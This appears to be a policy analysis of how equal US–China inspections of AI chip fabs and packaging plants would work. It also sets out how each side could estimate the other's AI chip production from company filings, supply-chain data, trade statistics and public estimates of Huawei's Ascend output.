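# Equal Inspection of Chip Plants and What the United States and China Would Each Learn

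## What equal inspection of chip plants would involve

Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit the computing power available for artificial intelligence. Most of that power comes from AI chips, which are processors built to train or run AI models in data centres. A country would need to know roughly how many AI chips another country had to check whether it was keeping to a limit. One way to find out is to inspect the plants that make the chips.

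Suppose the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's chip plants under equal access, with the same kinds of site, number of visits and procedures for both sides. American inspectors would probably learn a good deal more than Chinese inspectors, because anyone can already estimate the output of American chip designers fairly well from company filings, while much of China's output is hard to estimate from outside. Equal access could therefore favour the United States. The size of that advantage would depend partly on what there is to count in a chip plant and how inspectors could count it.

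### Why an agreement needs a production count

A state that restrains itself while its rival does not could end up at a strategic disadvantage, so neither is likely to accept limits unless it can check that the other is keeping to them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this checking into establishing what the known data centres are doing and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Chips are a natural thing to count because they are physical objects. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that the other crucial inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are harder to control verifiably.

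Inspectors could search for data centres or track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips, whereas fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that the search gets harder as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because inspectors have to find smaller facilities that look like ordinary buildings. They report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, had identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

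Six of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared call for tracking chip production, and three call for sending inspectors into the factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start monitoring at fabrication and halt production wherever tracking was not feasible.

A factory visit yields a flow, the number of chips made in a month or a year. A limit on computing power usually concerns a stock, all the chips that a country has. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

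chips at the end = chips at the start + production + imports − exports − chips retired

Chips differ in power, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022.

Production is only one term in that sum, but rapid growth makes it a large one. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that pace, the latest two years would account for 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%, of all the computing power ever sold. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also puts the last two years of shipments at a large majority of the total, even if chips never wore out. So if growth continued, within two years inspectors who began counting today would have seen most of the stock being made.

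A cap on production would slow the rise in the share of chips made since inspections began. If output were frozen at its latest yearly level, that share would be only about 55% after two years. Older chips, which each side would have to declare and the other would have to find, would therefore matter for longer.

Even a perfect count at Chinese factories would miss the foreign chips that China imports. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and China's share includes both foreign and domestic chips.

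### From design to finished chip

*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the production chain, which starts with design. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer and produces files that describe the chip's physical layout. These files are used to make photomasks, which work like stencils for printing the pattern onto silicon. The files and masks would show an inspector which chip a plant was equipped to make, but not how many.

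The next stop is a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, typically discs 300 millimetres across, in a process with hundreds of steps. (A foundry is a company that runs fabs for other firms' designs.) Wafers are easy to count. The difficulty lies in getting from wafers to chips, because each wafer holds dozens of dies, the separate pieces of silicon that will become processors, and many dies fail their tests. Epoch AI models the supply chain with a relation that comes to this:

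finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Each yield is the share that survives the step, and the number of dies per wafer needs adjusting for chips that use more than one die. Die yields at advanced fabs typically run from 50% to 85%, and packaging yields on mature lines from 95% to 99%. If inspectors at a hypothetical fab counted exactly 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, the number of finished chips could be anything from 28,500 to about 50,500. Even with an exact wafer count, their estimate would be uncertain by a factor of nearly 1.8.

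Fabs also make many chips that are not for AI. In 2025 the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 10% of the advanced wafer capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Apple alone probably took more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined. Inspectors would therefore learn little about AI chip production from a wafer total unless they also knew which designs were on the wafers.

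High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor die, comes from other factories. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* names three main producers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which ship it to TSMC. Modern AI chips cannot be finished without HBM, so the amount a country makes or imports limits how many it can produce. The limit depends on the chip's design. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and the H100 has 80, so the memory for 1,000 B300s would be enough for 3,600 H100s.

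Dies and memory are combined at a packaging plant, usually on a different site from the fab. Workers there cut up the wafers, test the dies, package the good ones and test the finished chips at extreme temperatures and voltages. This is much the best place to count chips, because testing has already removed the failures and each chip is a separate object that could carry its own identifier. Inspectors would also have fewer unrelated products to exclude, since the four American designers used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025, along with about 90% of the world's HBM by value. Plants in Taiwan make most American-designed AI chips, so visits to plants on American soil alone would miss them. James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that even dies made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell chips went to Taiwan for packaging.

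Inspectors comparing a fab's records with a packaging plant's would have to allow for the delay between the two stages. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. A fab's output for March and a packaging plant's output for March are therefore mostly different chips. TSMC's percentages are also a poor guide to Chinese plants, because Huawei's Ascend chips are made through a separate manufacturing chain.

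### What inspectors could do

Much of the thinking about inspections of chip plants starts from nuclear treaties. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) worked out how each of the methods nuclear inspectors use might apply to AI chips. Baker wanted to show that reliable checking was possible, and was explicitly not proposing a policy. In Baker's scheme, each state declares its AI chips and the machines that make them, and inspectors then test the declaration against the ways a state might cheat.

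The simplest way to cheat is to declare every machine but understate their output. To catch this, Baker proposed monitoring production with instruments on the machines or their power systems, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and "perimeter portal continuous monitoring", a permanent watch on the plant's exits for undeclared shipments. A state might instead hide extra machines inside a declared plant. Inspectors would then search the building, compare it with its declared layout to find secret rooms, and watch the gates for machines coming in as well as chips going out.

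Inspectors cannot be posted at the gate of a wholly secret plant, so Baker relied instead on satellites and other national intelligence, the sales records of companies that supply chip plants, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site.

Baker proposed monitoring what leaves the fab. A packaging plant seems like a better place to count chips, because a fab may ship wafers with an unknown number of working dies.

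Periodic visits would reveal less than permanent monitoring, but inspectors could still use them to estimate the most a fab could produce. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests basing this estimate on the fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips with light. The fab may make far fewer AI chips than the estimate, since it may run below capacity or make phone processors instead, but the measurement exposes few of the host's secrets. One precedent the paper cites is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors tour a chemical plant, draw up an inspection plan, examine the site and review its records.

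How much of a plant inspectors need to see depends on the rule they are checking. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples, a maximum number of chips and a requirement to make only authorised designs. Inspectors may be able to check the first by counting packages at an exit. To check the second, they must examine the chips themselves, perhaps by taking samples midway through production, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. This closer inspection worsens what Harack and colleagues call the transparency–security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure.

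The large verification reports of 2025 are mostly about what installed chips do, but some of their methods would work at factories too. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of checking. States could set up the first two with little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, or how well they lie.

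Baker tentatively judged the full 2023 scheme highly reliable. Its estimated direct costs were lower than those of nuclear inspections or "roughly similar" to them, meaning less than ten times as large. The nuclear record supports some of this optimism. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but an earlier one that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A deal that covered only declared chip plants would have the same weakness.

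Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried about secret fabs, at least for now, because a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. Their argument depends on the supply chain being concentrated in TSMC, the three memory makers and ASML, the only manufacturer of the most advanced lithography machines, so it applies less well to Huawei's separate chain.

Challenge inspections also require somebody to know where to look. Baker found four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the agency started mainly or entirely from intelligence services' tips. Two governments with the same right to demand inspections could therefore get very different use out of it, depending on their spies and satellites.

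### Three meanings of "symmetric"

Negotiators could call an inspection deal symmetric if it gives both sides equal rights, which is all that equal access promises. They could also call it symmetric if it reduces each side's uncertainty about the other's output by the same amount, or if it leaves both sides with the same error range in their estimates, wherever they started.

Two countries with equal inspection rights can learn different amounts, as a hypothetical example shows. Before any inspection, country A's baseline knowledge lets it estimate country B's yearly chip output to within 50%, while B can estimate A's to within 10%. Each then sends teams to count chips at the other's packaging plants, and both counts are accurate to within 5%. Both countries had the same rights and end with the same uncertainty, but A's error has shrunk by 45 percentage points and B's by only five. Limiting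 A's gain to five points as well would leave it with an error of 45% and little reason to bother with inspections.

Equal inspection rights do not guarantee that both countries will be left with equal uncertainty. Ten visits a year cover a country with five plants much better than a country with fifty. Even if the uncertainty is the same percentage for both countries, the number of chips can differ, because 5% of ten million chips is 500,000 and 5% of one million is 50,000.

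When enforcing a limit, the remaining uncertainty matters most because it determines how many chips the other side could make unnoticed. What each side learns matters more in the bargaining beforehand, since a government that expects to learn little from the other side's plants has to ask what it is getting in exchange for opening its own.

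## Counting American-designed chips from company filings

Without any inspections, China's government could probably estimate to within about 15% how many AI chips Nvidia sells. Nvidia publishes its revenue and analysts know roughly what its chips sell for, so dividing revenue by price gives a count. This works less well for the chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. One public estimate of Amazon's chip stock was nearly double the number Amazon later gave.

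### What American companies have to disclose

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and its rules require companies listed on American stock exchanges to publish financial reports every quarter and to have independent accountants audit their annual accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify each report. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. An anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also applies to what executives tell investors outside these reports. These laws apply to Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Broadcom, which helps Google build its chips.

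Disclosure duties exist to protect investors, so they concern money rather than chips. A company has to report its revenue and break it down by main line of business. No rule makes it publish how many chips it sold, which models they were or what each one cost, so outsiders get unit numbers only when an executive decides to mention them.

Nvidia took only 23 days to publish its results for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year before. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the filing, divides this into $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from other buyers. The split helps show who owns the chips, but an analyst counting them also needs to know which models Nvidia sold.

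### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales with a calculation that comes to this:

chips sold = compute revenue × the chip generation's share of it ÷ average price

Compute revenue is the part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that comes mainly from chips and servers. The rest comes from networking, the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute has made up 80–85% of data-centre revenue in recent years, and came to about $263 billion between early 2022 and October 2025. It also includes a little software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware.

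The next step is to divide the revenue by chip generation. Most of Nvidia's sales in 2023 and 2024 came from the Hopper generation, which consists mainly of the H100 and its successor, the H200. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, took over during 2025. Nvidia does not consistently publish the split, but its executives reveal a good deal about it when they discuss results with investors. For example, they put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and at nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter.

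Prices are the weakest part of the calculation. Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips, and large customers negotiate discounts, so Epoch AI collects figures from journalists and analysts. For the H100, these ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000. It was sometimes unclear whether a price was for a bare chip or for a chip's share of a complete server, which costs considerably more. Epoch AI settled on $27,000–35,000 for Hopper chips sold in 2023 and $22,000–30,000 for those sold in 2025.

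The method gives about $126 billion of revenue for the Hopper generation, excluding the versions made for China. That is 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000, so a plausible difference in the assumed price changes the count by a fifth. Epoch AI's full model, which samples repeatedly from the ranges for price and revenue share, gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025.

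In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Huang's slide showed 6 million for Blackwell because it counted the two dies in each chip separately. Rounding is unlikely to explain the Blackwell gap, since Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million chips would have appeared on the slide as about 5 million. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, or that it credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

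The two errors nearly cancel in the total, 6.84 million chips against 7 million. They cancel less well in computing power, where the estimate is about 7% too low, because Epoch AI rates a Blackwell chip at about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

The Hopper result is also weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it looks. Epoch AI's changelog for January 2026 describes a bug that had made Hopper prices too high and the count too low. Fixing it pushed the count above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had started. That was a reasonable use of new evidence, but the model's Hopper count now partly reflects the number used to check it. The 15% error on Blackwell, which Epoch AI left unresolved, is probably a better guide to how large the method's errors can be.

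A Chinese analyst could apply the same method to Nvidia's latest quarter. If compute was still 80–85% of data-centre revenue, and every chip was a B300 at Epoch AI's estimated price of $38,000–49,000, Nvidia sold between 1.8 and 2.4 million chips. Nvidia's actual mix of chips was more varied. It has also begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, although Epoch AI found that Nvidia had recognised no revenue from Rubin by the end of July. Each new generation makes the estimate less accurate until analysts learn what the chips cost and how fast they are selling.

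### Chips that companies make for themselves

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and until recently used nearly all of them in its own data centres. It does not disclose how many it has. Because Google was not selling the chips, its accounts contain no TPU sales revenue to divide by a price, and they include the cost of buying the chips only as part of total capital spending.

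Epoch AI works around this by looking at the seller. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished layouts and orders the chips from TSMC. Broadcom does report its revenue from AI semiconductors, which was $12.2 billion in 2024, including networking products. Its executives said that custom AI chips made up roughly 65–70% of that, or $8–8.5 billion. Some of those chips were for Meta, which reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom that year, leaving $7–7.5 billion for Google. Meta had to disclose its spending only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board.

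The price is harder still to estimate, because TPUs had no open market. Epoch AI estimates the cost of each model's processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit. It thinks Broadcom keeps between 50% and 65% of the price as gross margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and about $14,300 at the higher one, so the same revenue would mean 43% more chips at the lower margin. For the seventh-generation TPU, Epoch AI's central price is $12,000, while other analysts' estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

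Analysts also have to guess which TPU models Broadcom was delivering in each quarter. In January 2026, after hearing from experts, Epoch AI revised its estimates to assume that Google had switched to new models faster. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%. Such a mistake would matter much more under a treaty that limited computing power than under one that limited the number of chips.

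The uncertainty in Epoch AI's January 2026 data varies between chips. The table gives estimated sales in the third quarter of 2025 with 90% intervals, which are ranges that Epoch thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true number.

| Chip | Designer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Nvidia | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 | 1.4 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 1.6 |
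| MI350X | AMD | 36,000 | 27,000–47,000 | 1.7 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |

AMD sells its chips on the open market, as Nvidia does, but it reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as one figure. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that AI chips made up between 25% and 40% of that figure. A good estimate therefore requires a company both to sell its AI chips to outsiders and to report the revenue from them separately.

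Broadcom's figures are becoming harder to break down as its business grows. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts its AI semiconductor revenue at $16.7 billion in one quarter of 2026, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that it has started shipping chips to OpenAI as well. Sales of TPUs to outside buyers may eventually help by providing more evidence about prices. Even so, Epoch AI already estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

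### How the Trainium2 estimate went wrong

Amazon's main in-house chip in 2025 was Trainium2, and its biggest user was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amazon published no Trainium2 revenue figures that Epoch AI could use to calculate quarterly chip counts, so Epoch AI began with two large campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated that the two campuses held about 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025.

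It then had to estimate how many Trainium2 chips were elsewhere. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the total at about 2.5 million and noted in its data that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

The count of chips at the two campuses may have been about right. If they had 1 million chips, that was 40% of all Trainium2s given a total of 2.5 million, or about 71% given Amazon's figure. There was little evidence about how many chips were elsewhere. Analysts had reported that Anthropic used more Trainium2 chips than Amazon's other services did, but nobody outside the companies knew how many more. Epoch AI later formalized this reasoning in a model that left out Amazon's announcement, and estimated 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure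 is near the bottom of that range.

Amazon's announcement is also ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running. Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way. The number of older Amazon chips is much less certain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to 1 million, although each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power.

The error of nearly 80% applied to Trainium2, which was a small part of the total for American-designed chips. The 1.1 million chips that Epoch AI removed were equal to about 740,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which accompanied the first release of the data, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so the correction was about 5% of that. Nvidia, the company that Epoch AI is most confident about, accounted for over 60% of computing power. Beijing's estimate of the American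 total could therefore be fairly good even if its estimate for Amazon was poor. Beijing would be worse at noticing a deliberate shift of production from Nvidia's chips to in-house ones.

### Evidence from suppliers, customs and satellites

Beijing would not have to rely on the designers' own figures. TSMC publishes its revenue every month, as Taiwan requires of listed companies. The monthly total is a weak guide to AI chip production, because AI chips use so little of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity that a change in Apple's orders could hide a substantial change in orders for AI chips. Figures for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be much more useful, because AI chips use most of both.

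Packaging data would have helped with Trainium2. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used estimates of how TSMC was dividing its packaging capacity to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that production in 2024 had been about a quarter of the 2025 level. Together these imply a total of just under 1.4 million, almost exactly Amazon's figure. This suggests that evidence from the supply chain can correct a bad estimate made from data centres, though one success does not prove that the method is reliable, and the forecast could easily have gone out of date during the year.

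Trade statistics could show how many chips there are and where they are going. South Korea, home to two of the three main memory makers, publishes preliminary chip export figures several times a month, and Taiwan publishes monthly trade data. The Federal Reserve (2026) has compiled a monthly series of AI-related imports that begins in January 2022. However, customs codes have no category for AI chips. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in, and countries imported $304 billion of goods under that code in 2023. Nvidia's compute revenue over roughly the same period was $38.9 billion, so most of that trade was probably in other kinds of processor. Many AI chips also cross borders already installed in servers, which have a different code.

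Satellite images provide a minimum count, because a data centre that analysts have found must contain some chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites by September 2026. This coverage makes it harder for a company to exaggerate or conceal the largest projects. It helps much less in counting chips spread across smaller buildings, and even for known sites Epoch AI usually allows for error by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

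### What the filings leave out

A good production count does not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that own them, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. The timing is also uncertain. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later. Sales figures also exclude finished chips that Nvidia still has in stock, so a company could build up a reserve that would not appear in its revenue until the chips were sold.

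If a buyer in another country secretly sends Nvidia chips on to China, the production count is still correct because Nvidia's revenue includes the sale, but the chips are counted in the wrong country. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips separately, mainly from criminal indictments and journalism, which cover only discovered cases. China's government may well know more about these chips than the American government does.

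Another gap in the filings is how many chips the American government holds. A government agency could buy servers through an ordinary supplier, and Nvidia would include the chips in its revenue without naming the agency. Beijing could then estimate Nvidia's total chip sales well without knowing how many of the chips were in military or intelligence data centres. This matters more for checking a limit on particular users than for checking a limit on production.

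Some chips are missing from the public counts. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips. Microsoft has published little about the chips it designs, and private chip companies do not have to publish accounts. Epoch AI thinks that the designers it leaves out together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### Whether Beijing would believe the records

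These estimates all assume that the companies report their revenue honestly. That seems safe in normal times, because executives who lied would risk prison and expensive lawsuits from investors. But the criminal penalties depend on American prosecutors. If China suspected the American government of secretly stockpiling chips, it could hardly count on that government to punish the companies helping it.

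American law allows some secrecy. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the head of a national security agency, acting under presidential authority, exempt a company by written order from the Act's record-keeping duties on matters of national security. The exemption does not cover defrauding investors, but Chinese officials would still have reason to ask whether anyone had used it for chips.

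A company might not need to falsify its accounts to hide chips. The revenue method assumes that customers pay close to the market price, but a government could arrange to pay much less. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If Nvidia sold 100,000 of them to an agency at cost, the sale would bring in $640 million, or 0.6% of its latest quarterly data-centre revenue, while the chips could be around 5% of the quarter's output. An analyst working from revenue would almost certainly miss them.

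TSMC and the memory makers would be more likely to notice, since they would have to supply the parts whatever price the agency paid. To keep the order secret, the American government would probably need help from companies in Taiwan and South Korea. This might not reassure China much, because both places depend heavily on the United States for their defence. China would presumably put more trust in its own satellites and spies, and in Chinese companies within the supply chain, such as Foxconn Industrial Internet, which is listed in Shanghai and assembles AI servers.

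Filings from before any negotiations should be easier to believe than later ones. Nvidia had little reason in 2024 to disguise its sales from a future treaty partner, and it could not easily rewrite those reports now. Once negotiations began, Beijing could suspect that any new report had been written to mislead it. As sales grew, the earlier filings would cover a shrinking share of the chips. Chinese inspectors at packaging plants could then be considerably more useful to Beijing than the small errors in today's estimates suggest.

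## Counting China's chips from outside

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and its Ascend line made up about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies sold in 2025. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made that year range from 200,000 to 812,000. Most of the gap probably comes from counting different things, because the estimates that cover finished chips of every model agree to within about 16%. Analysts agree much less about how many of the chips were Huawei's most powerful model, or how many Huawei could have made without foreign parts.

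### What each estimate counts

Huawei's two main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B, which has one large processor die, and the 910C, which has two. Epoch AI puts a 910B at about 0.35 H100-equivalents and a 910C at about 0.77.

The lowest estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. He told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Colaco quoted him as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". Capacity is not the same as shipments, especially for a company with a stockpile of parts.

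Other estimates were much higher. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the year's output at 805,000. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000, while Bloomberg reported about 300,000 for the 910C alone. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

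| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | not given | not given | up to 200,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| IDC | not given | not given | about 812,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |

Bloomberg's figure looks low beside the totals only because it leaves out the 910B. It is close to Bernstein's figure for the 910C but less than half of SemiAnalysis's. This disagreement over the number of 910Cs affects the estimates of computing power. Bernstein's mix of chips equals about 390,000 H100-equivalents and SemiAnalysis's about 550,000, so a 15% difference in the number of chips becomes a 42% difference in computing power.

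Epoch AI sided with SemiAnalysis on the 910C because SemiAnalysis gave a far more detailed analysis, while the other estimates had reached the public only through news reports. Epoch AI's own estimate was 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. That interval seems too narrow for a figure built on other analysts' estimates, since its top is only 1.4 times its bottom. The H100-equivalent total for Bernstein's mix of chips falls well outside it.

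The agreement between SemiAnalysis and IDC is some comfort, although neither has published enough to show that it worked independently of the other.

The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips that Huawei could make from dies produced in China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that US government sources put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 chips, while estimates of 700,000 or more include dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. Epoch AI suggests a similar explanation. If this explanation is right, most of the gap between the estimates comes from whether they count the TSMC dies.

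But that would leave a larger disagreement about how much Chinese fabs can make. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. In the same article, they put Huawei's potential output at about 1.2 million chips if it had enough memory. Both numbers are at least six times the Commerce Department's. So the experts roughly agree on how many chips Huawei finished in 2025, but they may disagree widely about how many China could make by itself.

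### The dies that Sophgo ordered

American export rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Huawei got around them through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered dies from TSMC as if for its own use. Rhodium Group names a second intermediary, PowerAir. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo in 2024, and Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

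The scheme came to light in October 2024, after TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die in a 910B. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. A year later, TechInsights took apart a 910C and found that its critical parts came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

These dies could have supplied Huawei's entire output for two years. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, the chips Huawei finished in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2 million dies, counting two for each 910C. If a fifth of the packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies. But Huawei also used some dies from SMIC, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026.

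If American inspectors had counted every wafer at SMIC in 2025, they would have missed all the TSMC dies, and so perhaps most of the chips that Huawei finished that year. They would also have counted some SMIC dies that were still waiting for memory and were not yet finished chips. The first error would have made their estimate of finished chips too low and the second would have made it too high, and the inspectors could not have determined from SMIC alone which error was larger.

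Inspectors at the packaging plants would have counted 910Cs regardless of where their dies came from. If they compared their count with SMIC's records, they might have noticed that Huawei was finishing more chips than SMIC had supplied dies for. But they would still not have known how many foreign dies were left. At about 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would fill at least 36,000 wafers. Standard carriers hold 25 wafers each, so the stock would fit in about 1,450 of them. An agreement that covered plants but not warehouses would leave perhaps a million chips uncounted.

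The American government could also count these dies through TSMC, which knew how many it had made. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea have records of the parts Huawei imports, but the records of SMIC's dies are mainly in China. As Huawei replaces foreign parts with Chinese ones, its output will probably become harder to estimate from outside.

### From SMIC's wafers to finished chips

To estimate how many chips Huawei could make from Chinese dies, analysts start with SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated that it would reach 45,000 advanced wafers (7-nanometre class or better) a month by the end of 2025, a figure they called conservative. Analysts then have to estimate what share of the wafers goes to Ascend chips and how many of the dies work.

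Larger dies are more likely to fail. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the share of good dies falls exponentially with their area:

die yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with one of Huawei's phone processors, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the wafer has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 18% of the 910C's dies would work, because each measures about 665 square millimetres. The dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 950 measure roughly 400 square millimetres, so 35% would work. Huawei probably made them smaller to raise the yield. Designers can often switch off damaged parts of a die, so real yields may be higher.

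As an example, suppose SMIC used 10% of its advanced capacity for 910C dies for a year:

- 45,000 wafers a month × 12 × 10% = 54,000 wafers
- 54,000 wafers × 80 dies = 4.32 million dies
- 4.32 million × 18% die yield = about 778,000 good dies
- 778,000 ÷ 2 dies per chip × 80% packaging yield = about 311,000 chips

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Chips per year | High ÷ low |
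|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 45,000–60,000 | 311,000–415,000 | 1.3 |
| Ascend's share of them | 5%–44% | 156,000–1.37 million | 8.8 |
| Die yield | 8%–34% | 138,000–588,000 | 4.3 |
| Packaging yield | 70%–90% | 272,000–350,000 | 1.3 |

The top of the range for Ascend's share is 20,000 wafers a month, the most that Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would need in their main scenario. The range for die yield corresponds to a 60% to 80% yield on the phone processor, so an analyst who misjudged that yield by only ten percentage points could be wrong by a factor of two about the 910C.

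SMIC's total capacity is the easiest of these inputs to see from outside, since new buildings are visible and equipment makers report their sales, but it is one of the least important. Ascend's share of the wafers matters most, and it can change without any new construction. Huawei's phones use the same production lines. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article about the shortage of Ascend chips, reports that Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said China's advanced capacity cannot meet the demand for both phones and AI chips. The House committee's letter cites a report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. Inspectors at SMIC could measure Ascend's share directly if they could see which designs were on the wafers.

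Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these plants could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. They think Huawei owns and runs the plants, even though other companies' names are on them. An inspection agreement would have to list those plants too.

### Memory as the ceiling

Huawei's output depends on its supply of good dies or memory, whichever runs out first. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each.

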